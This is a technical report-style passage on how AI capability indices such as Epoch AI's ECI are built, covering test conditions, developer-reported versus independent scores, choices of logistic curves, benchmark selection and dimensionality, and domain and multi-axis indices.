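The available scores may come from different test conditions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 four-option science questions. Each program gives the model different instructions, and their default temperature, which controls how random the answers are, varies from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different instructions and temperatures on one OpenAI model, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, the difference was not statistically significant.

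Instructions affect scores more for models that fail to follow them. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives no credit for answers in the wrong format, and one early model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

Test conditions have a larger effect on agent benchmarks. A scaffold is the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools, such as a code editor. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI. On tau-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated user, the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between two ways of connecting to its model. After Epoch AI upgraded its setup for SWE-bench Verified, many of the same models scored higher, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

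Reasoning effort can matter even more, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the mock mathematics competition. Evaluators don't always run the same questions either. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 67% to 71%.

Outside companies that host open models also add errors. Some cut answers short or refuse requests when they are busy, and Epoch AI counted each of these failures as a wrong answer in its experiment. One ignored the setting for reasoning effort. The problems were worse for a recently released model than for an established one, so early scores for new open models may be too low.

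Reporting the best of several runs raises scores. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of four runs will be about 2 points too high on average, and the best of 16 about 3.5 points. A developer can also ask the model each question many times and submit the most common answer. This may really improve performance, but the score isn't comparable with one based on single answers.

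### Do developers' scores hold up?

Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own results, using one leading model from each company:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
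| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |

The published score for an eighth model, Mistral Large, came from a third party and was 2.7 points below Epoch AI's. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that developers rarely overstate their results systematically.

The data are also compatible with a small bias. Six of the seven scores reported by developers are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. Epoch AI's standard errors of 2 to 3 points probably reflect mostly which questions happened to be in the test. Both sides used the same questions, so this source of error largely cancels out when their scores are compared, and the significance test was less likely to detect a real difference than it appears.

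Some gaps are larger. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different test settings but could not identify which ones. GPQA Diamond is one of the easier benchmarks to reproduce, so close agreement on it is weak evidence of agreement on agent benchmarks, where each developer can choose its own scaffold.

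### How Epoch AI mixes its sources

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which is generated from the index's settings, lists 59 benchmarks. The figure of 41 in the overview is probably older. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14.

In its reply to critics, Epoch AI accepts that developers may report only their best results, which could bias an index built on those alone. It argues that its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the problem because their results are published whether or not they are flattering. This is a good answer for new models, because all but one of the 14 developer-reported benchmarks date from 2022 or earlier. Selective reporting would therefore mainly affect older models and the start of the trend. Leaderboards can still be inconsistent, and many do not use the same scaffold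 for every model.

Keeping one kind of source per benchmark also helps because the fit can absorb a bias that all the scores share. If every score on Easy is inflated by 0.5 logits, the fit lowers the difficulty of Easy by 0.5 and leaves the capabilities unchanged. If only B's score is inflated, a fit to the logits raises B by 0.25, and C and D by 0.125 each, because they connect to A partly through B. Inflation is therefore more of a problem when it differs between developers than when they all share it.

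Many models have scores for several settings, such as different levels of reasoning effort. Epoch AI lists these settings separately in some of its data, but the current index merges them if they share a model name and release date. It keeps the highest score on each benchmark to capture the most a model can do.

But the merged row may describe a performance that no single setting achieves. If high effort is best for mathematics and low effort for an agent test, the row combines the two. Taking the maximum also favors models with more settings. For a model with three equally good settings and the same 2-point variation as before, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. Claude Fable 5 has four effort settings in the Policy Lab's data, while most early models had only one, so the rule may slightly exaggerate progress. (Averaging many runs per setting, as Epoch AI does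 on most of its own tests, keeps this effect small.)

The Policy Lab instead treats each effort setting as a separate model. This avoids the upward bias but leaves fewer scores for each setting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos choose one standard setting per model, usually the one its developer emphasizes. This is simpler but leaves the choice partly to the developer.

### Correcting for the source

An index builder can add the source to the latent-variable formula:

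expected score = σ(a × (c − d) + g),

where g is 0 for independent scores and has one estimated value for developers' scores. To estimate g, the builder needs both kinds of score for the same models on the same benchmark. The average gap of 1.1 points on GPQA Diamond would correspond to a g of about 0.06. There is no reason to expect the same value on SWE-bench Verified, or for every developer, and estimating separate values would take many more paired results than Epoch AI's comparison contains. A less demanding option is to assume that developers' scores are noisier, so that they count for less.

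Another check is to fit the index separately to different groups of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks for which at least one major developer had published a score with ten for which none had. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a ninth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, with an average p-value of 0.22. They found no clear sign of selective reporting or training for the test, but with so few benchmarks they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

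The strictest remedy is to use only independent scores. This removes developers' influence over what gets published but leaves more gaps. Epoch AI can test only models it has access to, so it has no results of its own for PaLM or Gopher, two early Google models. Dropping the 14 developer-reported benchmarks would also remove most of the easy tests that distinguish between 2023 models.

More paired results would make all of these corrections easier. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors test each new model twice, once with the company's preferred tools and once with a standard setup, and publish both scores when the model is released.

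## How do benchmark S-curves shape the combined trend?

The four invented models improve in equal steps of 1.5, but none of the three benchmarks shows steady progress. With the true scores from the complete table, the gains are:

| | A to B | B to C | C to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Middle | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Hard | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Average of Easy and Middle | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
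| Average of Middle and Hard | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Average of all three | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Progress seems to slow down on Easy because the later models score close to the maximum, and it seems to speed up on Hard because the early models score close to zero. For the same four models, an average of Easy and Middle would show a slowdown, while an average of Middle and Hard would show an acceleration.

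The average of all three is nearly straight because their difficulties, 0, 2 and 4, are evenly spaced, so each benchmark's curve steepens as the previous one flattens. At an expected score of p, a logistic curve with a slope of 1 rises by p(1 − p) per unit of capability, which is 0.25 at its midpoint and about 0.10 two units away. In a long row of benchmarks spaced two units apart, these rates add up to 0.501 for a model level with one of the benchmarks and 0.499 for a model halfway between two. The average therefore rises almost evenly, but only within the range of difficulties. A fifth model, 1.5 above D, would average only 0.11 higher than D across Easy, Middle and Hard.

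A gap in difficulty between benchmarks produces a false plateau. If the index includes only Easy and a benchmark with a difficulty of 8, and three more models continue the equal steps after D, the average rises by 0.16, 0.07, 0.03, 0.05, 0.13 and 0.18 from one model to the next. AI progress then appears to stall and later accelerate.

GSM8K and the mock mathematics competition have such a gap between them. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 averages 0.465 on the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October 2024 version, released 19 months later, scored 0.09 on the competition, so its average could not exceed 0.545 even with a perfect score on GSM8K. Four months after that, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.58 on the competition with extended thinking, enough for an average of about 0.79. The ECI rises by 7.9 points over the first period and 5.6 over the second, so the average rose more than four times as much per ECI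 point in the second. (Extended thinking helps especially with competition mathematics, which explains part of the jump.)

### Choosing a curve

A latent-variable model corrects for these bends by using an assumed curve for each benchmark to convert scores into positions on a shared capability scale. A rise from 0.50 to 0.82 on Easy and one from 0.27 to 0.62 on Hard both count as a gain of 1.5 on that scale. The correction is less accurate when the assumed curve fits a benchmark poorly.

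Ho and colleagues started with a simpler model than the logistic curve, a clipped linear function. They supposed that scores stay at 0 while a benchmark is too hard, then rise linearly with capability until they reach 1, when the benchmark is too easy. They expected the corners of this function to be rounded in practice, so they chose the logistic curve as a smooth approximation.

The normal curve, which adds up the area under a bell curve, is another candidate. It has thinner tails than the logistic, so it approaches 0 and 1 faster. Chess organizations once used it for ratings and then switched to the logistic, because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted, as Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, explains. If all three curves have about the same steepness in the middle, they convert gains in score into these gains in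 capability:

| Gain in score | Logistic | Normal | Clipped linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 0.97 to 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

The curves almost agree in the middle but differ by a factor of 14 near the top. Even a close fit can hide such differences. Clipped lines can reproduce the complete four-model table with a typical error below 0.03, much less than the 0.10 typical of real scores. But with A fixed at 0 and D at 4.5, the steps between the models become about 1.4, 2.0 and 1.1. Middle is the only benchmark on which none of the four models has reached a flat part of the line, so the steps follow the gains on Middle. Adding more benchmarks of intermediate difficulty would make the steps more even, because a step on the steep part of one curve would fall on a flat part of another.

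In an appendix, Ho and colleagues compared the clipped line with the logistic curve on their real data. They used tenfold cross-validation, predicting each tenth of the scores from the rest. The two curves performed similarly well, with an R² of 0.868 for the clipped line and 0.864 for the logistic. The Akaike information criterion, another measure of fit, was 18 points better for the logistic. That would normally be strong evidence, but the calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally spread, and benchmark errors are neither.

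Ho and colleagues compared only the fit and did not publish the trend that the clipped line produces, so their test doesn't show that the trend would stay the same.

Their test also used least squares, which gives almost no weight to scores near 0 and 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* keeps the logistic curve but assumes less noise in that range, so those scores now count for more. With least squares, moving D from 4.5 to 5.5 changed the squared error on Hard about 800 times as much as on Easy. Under the new noise formula, with a noise level of 0.10 on both benchmarks, the ratio is about 40. The choice of curve may therefore matter more for the current ECI than it did in the appendix.

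### Floors and ceilings

Many benchmarks don't run from 0 to 1. Guessing sets a floor on multiple-choice tests, and faulty questions set a ceiling. A builder can include both in the formula:

expected score = f + (u − f) × σ(a × (c − d)),

where f is the floor and u the ceiling. The difficulty d then marks the midpoint between them. On a four-option test without errors, this is a score of 0.625 instead of 0.50.

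Ignoring either limit distorts the trend. Suppose Hard were a four-option test. The four models would then score 0.26, 0.31, 0.45 and 0.72. Now suppose instead that a tenth of Easy's questions had a wrong answer key, so that the models scored 0.45, 0.74, 0.86 and 0.89. A builder who took the logits of these scores without any correction would find these steps:

| | A to B | B to C | C to D |
|---|---|---|---|
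| True steps | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hard, ignoring the floor | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Easy, ignoring the ceiling | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The floor creates a false acceleration and the ceiling a false slowdown.

Epoch AI rescales scores before the fit, so that guessing counts as 0 and the highest possible score as 1. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead starts each benchmark's curve at the guessing level. The two methods treat lucky guesses differently. On a four-option test with 198 questions, the score of a model that only guesses has a standard deviation of about 0.03, or 0.04 after rescaling. The ECI's noise formula allows very little variation near 0, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 at an expected score of 0.01 when the noise level is 0.10. A model that guesses well by chance could therefore seem more capable than it is, although averaging many runs reduces the problem.

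Ceilings are harder to correct because someone has to find the faulty questions first. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers and 40% of those in its hardest. If a model can't get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the lower tiers was 0.57. Rescaling to that ceiling raises GPT-5's score from 0.27 to 0.47 and its logit by about 0.9. This would lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty by about 4 ECI points if its slope were as steep as ARC-AGI's, and by about 11 if it were as shallow as WeirdML's. Until someone finds its errors, a faulty benchmark looks harder than it is, and leading models seem to stall below a perfect score.

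### Why new benchmarks look too hard

Estimates of difficulty tend to be too high for new benchmarks, even when the questions are sound. Most models score close to 0 at first, on the flat part of the curve, so a builder has to guess where the steep part begins. In the earlier example of a new benchmark with a top score of 0.05, the best model's capability was 2.9 units below the benchmark's difficulty if the slope was 1, and 1.0 below if it was 3. Ho and colleagues found that leading models gained about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, they would take more than five years to reach a score of 0.50 if the slope was 1, and less than two if it was 3.

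With so little data, the fitting method largely determines the estimated slope. The penalty in the original fit pulled slopes towards 0, and the current prior pulls them towards the typical slope. If a new benchmark's true slope is steeper than the estimate, its estimated difficulty will be too high. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards were on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and about twice as steep when fitted without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty flattened the newer benchmarks more than the older ones.

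The error can be large, as in the mock mathematics competition. Four Claude models released between February and June 2024 have ECI values from 117.9 to 130 and scored 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 on it. A logistic curve fitted to the logits of those scores reaches 0.50 at an ECI of about 156, but later models with an ECI of about 138 score around 0.50. The estimate is about 18 points too high, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

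Extended thinking doesn't fully account for this, because Claude Opus 4 scores 0.42 in its plain mode with an ECI of 138.4. Another likely reason is that a few unusually easy problems gave weak models some early points. The real curve then starts to rise sooner, and more slowly, than a logistic curve with the right slope. (The ECI values come from a fit that already includes the later scores, so this is an illustration rather than a reconstruction of what a builder would have found in 2024.)

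### When the hard benchmarks run out

The top of the scale has the opposite problem, a shortage of hard benchmarks. If the best models score close to 1 on every benchmark, their estimated capabilities depend on the last few percentage points, where the choice of curve matters most. Suppose two models score 0.97 and 0.99 on the hardest benchmark. If the benchmark has a slope of 1, the logistic curve puts them 1.12 units apart, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Ho and colleagues' scale. The clipped line makes them nearly equal. If 1% of the questions are faulty, the second model's score is effectively perfect and sets no upper limit on its estimated capability.

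When a new model scores near the top of the available benchmarks, a handful of questions can determine whether it looks like a small step or a huge one. A penalty that pulls capabilities towards 0, as in the original method, would lower the estimates for the newest models and make progress appear to slow. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which keeps the worst cases out of the index but also leaves those models out of the trend for a while. Better statistics cannot replace harder benchmarks, which have to be introduced before the old ones saturate so that some models have informative scores on both.

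### Does every benchmark have the same curve?

The alternatives so far all apply one curve to every benchmark. Lewis considers the choice among such curves relatively minor. The correlation between models' ECI values and their ranks is about 0.97, so a chart of progress looks similar even if it plots ranks, which discard the size of the gaps between models. This is good evidence that the long-run rise doesn't depend on the curve, but much weaker evidence about its pace. Numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 also have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares, even though the squares rise slowly at first and quickly at the end.

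Lewis objects mainly to the assumption that all benchmarks have S-curves of the same shape. The ECI gives each benchmark its own difficulty and slope, but on any benchmark, whether it tests mathematics or software repair, a rise from 0.50 to 0.73 counts as much as one from 0.88 to 0.95. Lewis calls the assumption dubious in principle and only approximately true in practice.

If the benchmarks' curves don't share a shape, the scores no longer determine the form of the trend. Suppose A, B, C and D have capabilities of 0, 1, 3 and 7, so that each step is twice as large as the last. If each benchmark can have any rising curve, the curve for Easy can pass through 0.50, 0.82, 0.95 and 0.99 at those points, and the other two curves can match their own scores too. The fit is as good as before, but progress that looked steady now appears to accelerate. Mokken scaling, a version of item response theory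 that drops the shared shape, can therefore rank models but can't measure the gaps between them. For Lewis, this means that an apparently straight trend could hide a real slowdown if newer benchmarks separate models over narrower and narrower ranges of ability. A latent-variable model can detect that pattern only by assuming the shared shape.

The main argument for the assumption is that logistic curves with one capability value per model account for most of the variation in scores. If shapes differed greatly among benchmarks that cover the same range of capability, those benchmarks would imply different relative sizes for the steps between models, and the fit would be worse. Ho and colleagues also note that benchmark scores roughly follow an S-curve when plotted against time or training compute, neither of which they use in their fit.

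That defense is strongest where benchmarks overlap, and weakest where a long series most needs it. If one benchmark covers the early models and another the late ones, each can have a different shape without contradicting the other. A distortion that affects all benchmarks alike would also leave no trace in the fit, because it amounts to using a different scale. (Whether equal steps on the logistic scale are equal steps in capability is a separate question.)

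Real scores are also too noisy to show small differences in curve shape. The logistic and normal curves differ by a few hundredths at most. Falcon-40B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, two small open models, have almost the same ECI (104.4 and 104.2) but score 0.25 and 0.66 on GSM8K.

So the assumption of logistic curves is reasonable for showing that models have improved a great deal, but a modest bend in the trend, such as the one in 2024, needs a stricter test. An index builder could let each benchmark's curve depart from the logistic, refit the index, and measure how large the departures must be to remove the bend. If small departures are enough, the bend is not reliable evidence that the pace of progress changed.

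## How much depends on which benchmarks are included?

The choice of benchmarks matters because real models have different strengths, with one better at code and another at mathematics. If a single ability drove every score, the choice would hardly matter. Any set with enough shared models and a suitable range of difficulties would rank the models the same way, and a latent-variable fit would find the same relative gaps between them. The four invented models behave this way, since Easy and Middle imply the same steps as Middle and Hard.

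Suppose model J has an ability of 3 in coding and 1 in mathematics, while model K has 1.8 in both. If all benchmarks have the same slope and known difficulties, and a share s of them test coding, a one-number fit to the logits gives J a capability of 1 + 2s and K 1.8. J therefore ranks above K only if more than 40% of the benchmarks test coding. More data on J and K would not settle which model should rank higher, because that depends on how much weight coding should have.

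### One dimension or several?

Benchmark scores mostly rise and fall together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Like R², these figures are high partly because newer models do better on almost everything, so they are weaker evidence that benchmarks agree about models of the same age.

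In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI. He kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores using the five most similar neighbors in the data. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so a model gets a high value by doing well across the benchmarks.

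The second component was only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It gives positive weights to tests of agentic tasks, such as office work (0.42) and computer use (0.37 and 0.35 on two benchmarks). Its largest negative weights are for questions about videos (−0.35), visual physics (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham called the component "Claudiness". According to Ho and colleagues, the two components together explain most of the variance.

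The errors in Ho and colleagues' one-number fit show a similar pattern. The fit underrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and overrated several Claude models on GeoBench, so dropping GeoBench would tend to raise Claude models' overall scores and dropping SWE-bench Verified would tend to lower them. This doesn't independently support Burnham's result, because both analyses use essentially the same data.

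Burnham describes two possible reasons why one component dominates. A single underlying ability may improve performance on every task, or developers may be working on many unrelated skills at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. In the second case, however, the scores would stop moving together if developers began to specialize, and the choice of benchmarks would then matter more.

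Other studies found an even larger main component. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined 96 model configurations with scores on each of 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance and the second for about 8%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks, but its data also came from Artificial Analysis. Both collections are narrower than the ECI's, which probably explains part of the difference from Burnham's result.

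Researchers disagree about the number of dimensions. One early study found three factors in 29 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes another study, of 591 models, that found a general factor accounting for 65.6% of the variance and a narrower one for knowledge and reading. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors explain over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks those models share. The number of factors found depends on the tests and models in the sample, and on the rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to count.

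The results also depend on when the models were released. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the fall was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks dropped from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But the second group had only four models, so the first component would get at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were, and one unusual model could change the result.

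A more direct test is to use a single number to predict scores on a benchmark that the builder left out. Zhu did this for four benchmarks of professional and agentic work. An average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in the missing scores, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better only with linear methods, which gave the best predictions overall. One number therefore captures most of what these benchmarks measure, but the rest can still affect how models with similar averages rank.

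Safety benchmarks do not share a dominant dimension. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight of them and found three separate dimensions. Two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests ranked models almost identically, while one that rewards answering harmless requests correlated negatively with them. An average of all eight would count refusal twice and then partly offset it with the benchmark that rewards answering.

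### What happens when benchmarks are left out

Ho and colleagues refitted their model to 100 random selections of benchmarks. The median rate of progress was 0.54 capability units a year, close to the 0.55 in their main analysis, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. That range is roughly 10 to 15 points a year on the ECI's scale. The finding that models improved quickly therefore doesn't depend on any particular benchmark, but a different selection could lower the estimated pace by about a fifth. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 had a similar effect, reducing the rate to 0.42.

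Random selections of benchmarks show how much the result depends on individual benchmarks. They are a weak test of how much it depends on the mix of subjects, because they keep about the same mix as the full set. If two thirds of the benchmarks tested mathematics and code, most random selections would also be weighted toward those subjects.

Some benchmarks matter far more than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) removed one benchmark at a time from a collection of agent tests. Removing CORE-Bench Hard lost more information than removing a typical benchmark, because it had the most runs, the widest range of scores and the clearest signal. An index with 40 benchmarks can therefore depend mainly on a few of them.

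Changing which benchmarks are included can also have a large effect on the trend while barely affecting the ranking, so a builder who checks only the rankings would miss it. Zhu cites a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination (test questions leaking into training data) left the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but changed the index's rate of movement by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. If leaked questions raise the scores of all new models by similar amounts, the order stays the same while progress looks faster than it is.

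Anthropic's version of the ECI, which uses mostly internal benchmarks, put Claude Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend and the later Claude Opus 4.7 only about 1.0 above, according to figures quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The post cautions that Anthropic may optimize its models more for internal benchmarks than for public ones, which would exaggerate Mythos Preview's jump. Refitting the index with only public benchmarks would test this, if there were enough of them at Mythos Preview's level.

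### Splitting one benchmark into two

An index builder can change the mix without adding or removing any questions. Suppose an index has one coding benchmark and one mathematics benchmark. J's capability is (3 + 1)/2 = 2.0, ahead of K's 1.8. If the builder splits the mathematics benchmark into algebra and geometry, and J and K each do equally well on both halves, J falls to (3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.67, behind K. Splitting the coding benchmark instead would raise J to 2.33.

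The current ECI estimates a noise level for each benchmark, but this hardly reduces the extra weight a benchmark would gain from being split in two. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a noise level of 0.10. At a score of 0.50, luck in the choice of questions contributes a standard deviation of only about 0.02, and the rest of the noise comes mostly from differences in the models' strengths. If the benchmark were split into halves, each half would have a noise level of about 0.102 and about 95% of the original weight, so together they would count 1.9 times as much as the whole.

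Real collections contain many closely related benchmarks. Burnham's data list the hardest tier of FrontierMath separately from the other three, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos still have separate entries for the airline and retail parts of tau-bench after merging near-duplicates. Such divisions can be reasonable, because a harder tier provides information about stronger models. But whether a family of tests has one entry or three often depends on how its creators published the results.

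Fitting individual questions would make these divisions irrelevant but would give long tests more influence. MMLU, for example, has about 80 times as many questions as GPQA Diamond. A builder who wants each skill to have a fixed influence has to group related benchmarks and limit each group's weight, as with averages.

### The tilt towards checkable answers

Most benchmarks test things that are easy to mark. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Of the five benchmarks Epoch AI ran itself for that dataset, three tested mathematics, one science and one software repair. All five report the percentage of correct answers. Only one of the benchmarks from outside sources was a writing test scored with a rubric. Epoch AI looked for benchmarks that were widely used and not yet saturated, and ran only those that were easy to run, so tasks that need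 expert judges were less likely to be included.

This tilt may affect the trend because developers can train models on tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way. For example, if scores on checkable tasks rise by 1.0 logit a year and scores on other tasks by 0.4, the average rises by 0.94 logits a year when 90% of the benchmarks are checkable, but by only 0.70 when half are. Refitting the index to subsets of the existing benchmarks cannot reveal this difference if almost none of them test the skills that are improving more slowly.

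(Benchmark creators also tend to publish tests that current models find hard, which affects the trend in another way.)

### Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

One alternative to a single number is an index for each domain. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using their scores in one domain. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

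The values come with 90% intervals based partly on resampling each model's scores. For a model with two scores, the minimum required, each resample contains either both scores or one of them twice, so the interval is only a rough guide.

Domain indices can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than software over the long run. Suppose general capability rises by 1 unit a year, while the logits of mathematics scores rise by 2 and those of software scores by 0.5. The general fit therefore gives mathematics benchmarks a slope of 2 and software benchmarks a slope of 0.5. When the builder reuses those slopes for the domain indices, the yearly gains become 2/2 = 1 in mathematics and 0.5/0.5 = 1 in software. Readers of the indices can't see the difference in pace because the slopes have absorbed it.

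A sudden jump is still visible. If a new model gained 4 logits in mathematics in a year instead of the usual 2, its Math ECI would rise twice as fast as normal. Epoch AI says the indices can also show one model family overtaking another in a domain. But each index is anchored to the same two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so it can't show their strengths directly. If GPT-5 is unusually good at mathematics, other models get lower Math ECIs.

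The Cyber ECI needed new data because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. An early version in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* used about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks. The current version adds 34 to the general collection, refits all the benchmark difficulties and slopes by the older least-squares method, and then estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores. Some models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but no general ECI.

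### Four abilities instead of one

Another option is to estimate several abilities together, as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab does in its four-axis index, mainly to compare AI models with people. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. A single capability scale can't fit both patterns. The lab therefore left out eight benchmarks that people find easy from its one-number version. This choice directly affects how AI models compare with people.

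The four-axis version gives each test-taker abilities θ₁ to θ₄. A benchmark has a weight for each ability, a difficulty d and a guessing floor f:

expected score = f + (1 − f) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d).

All the weights are positive, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The lab also tried a formula in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but couldn't get a stable solution.

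The lab named the abilities after looking at which benchmarks depend most heavily on each:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, visual physics |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ |

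The fit treats nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, as additional test-takers. The best AI models score above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but below the experts in fluid intelligence. Using four abilities instead of one gave much better predictions of scores left out of the fit. Part of that improvement probably comes from including the human groups, whose profiles differ greatly from those of AI models, so it is weaker evidence that an index of AI models alone needs four numbers.

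The results also depend on which solution the computer finds. Four of the ten runs placed the human groups much lower on agentic capabilities than the other six did, by 2.7 units on average, and moved 18 older or smaller models. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. In the more common solution, the best models in late August 2026 were just reaching the level of skilled generalists on agentic tasks and were about a year from the level of expert committees. In the other, they were about to pass every human group. The solutions also differ on whether the best models have overtaken average humans in fluid intelligence. More human scores on agentic benchmarks would help decide between them.

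### An inclusion test

A builder can measure how much an index depends on its contents by refitting it with parts of the data missing. The ECI has 59 benchmarks from three kinds of source, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) groups Epoch AI's benchmarks into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. A full test would therefore take 67 refits:

| Left out in turn | Refits | What a large change would suggest |
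|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark | 59 | The result depends heavily on one test |
| Each domain | 5 | Models have different profiles, or domains improve at different rates |
| Each source | 3 | Test conditions or selective reporting affect the result |

Each refit should re-estimate the difficulties and slopes. Reusing the old estimates, as the domain indices do, would let the omitted benchmarks still influence the result. The builder should also merge closely related benchmarks before refitting. Otherwise, leaving out one half of a split benchmark would change little, because the other half would still be included.

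The builder should report each model's highest and lowest rank across the refits. All the comparisons should use the same models, because when a model drops out for lack of scores, those below it move up. If leaving out the developer-reported benchmarks disconnects the 2023 models from the rest, the builder should say that the comparison is impossible.

Slopes need more care because the ECI scale is anchored to two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025). The gain between them is 20 points in every refit, whichever benchmarks are included. The builder should therefore report separate slopes for the periods before and after the anchors, along with the slope for the whole series. It is also useful to check the distance from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a share of the distance between the anchors. That share is a quarter in Ho and colleagues' results. If removing the mathematics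 benchmarks reduced it to a tenth, the apparent speed-up after mid-2024 would be larger.

Leaving out a domain of 15 benchmarks, such as mathematics, removes far more data than leaving out a single test, so the slope is likely to change somewhat even if the domain is typical. To allow for this, the builder can remove 15 benchmarks at random a few hundred times and record how much the slope changes each time. If the slope changes more when the mathematics benchmarks are removed than in 95% of the random removals, the mix of subjects probably affects the trend. The builder should then publish the slope both with and without mathematics.

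## What does one point on a capability scale mean?

Readers learn little from a trend of 14 ECI points a year unless they know what a point means, which depends first on what kind of scale the index is.

On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning, as with finishing places in a race. The winner may have been one second ahead or one minute. On an interval scale, differences do too. The rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the rise from 20°C to 30°C, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the Celsius zero is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale has a true zero, so a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour task, whatever the unit.

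The same number can belong to different types of scale depending on how it is used. Someone who answers six out of ten questions correctly has 50% more correct answers than someone who answers four correctly, but Lewis points out that it would be absurd to call that person 50% better at mathematics.

### What the two anchors fix

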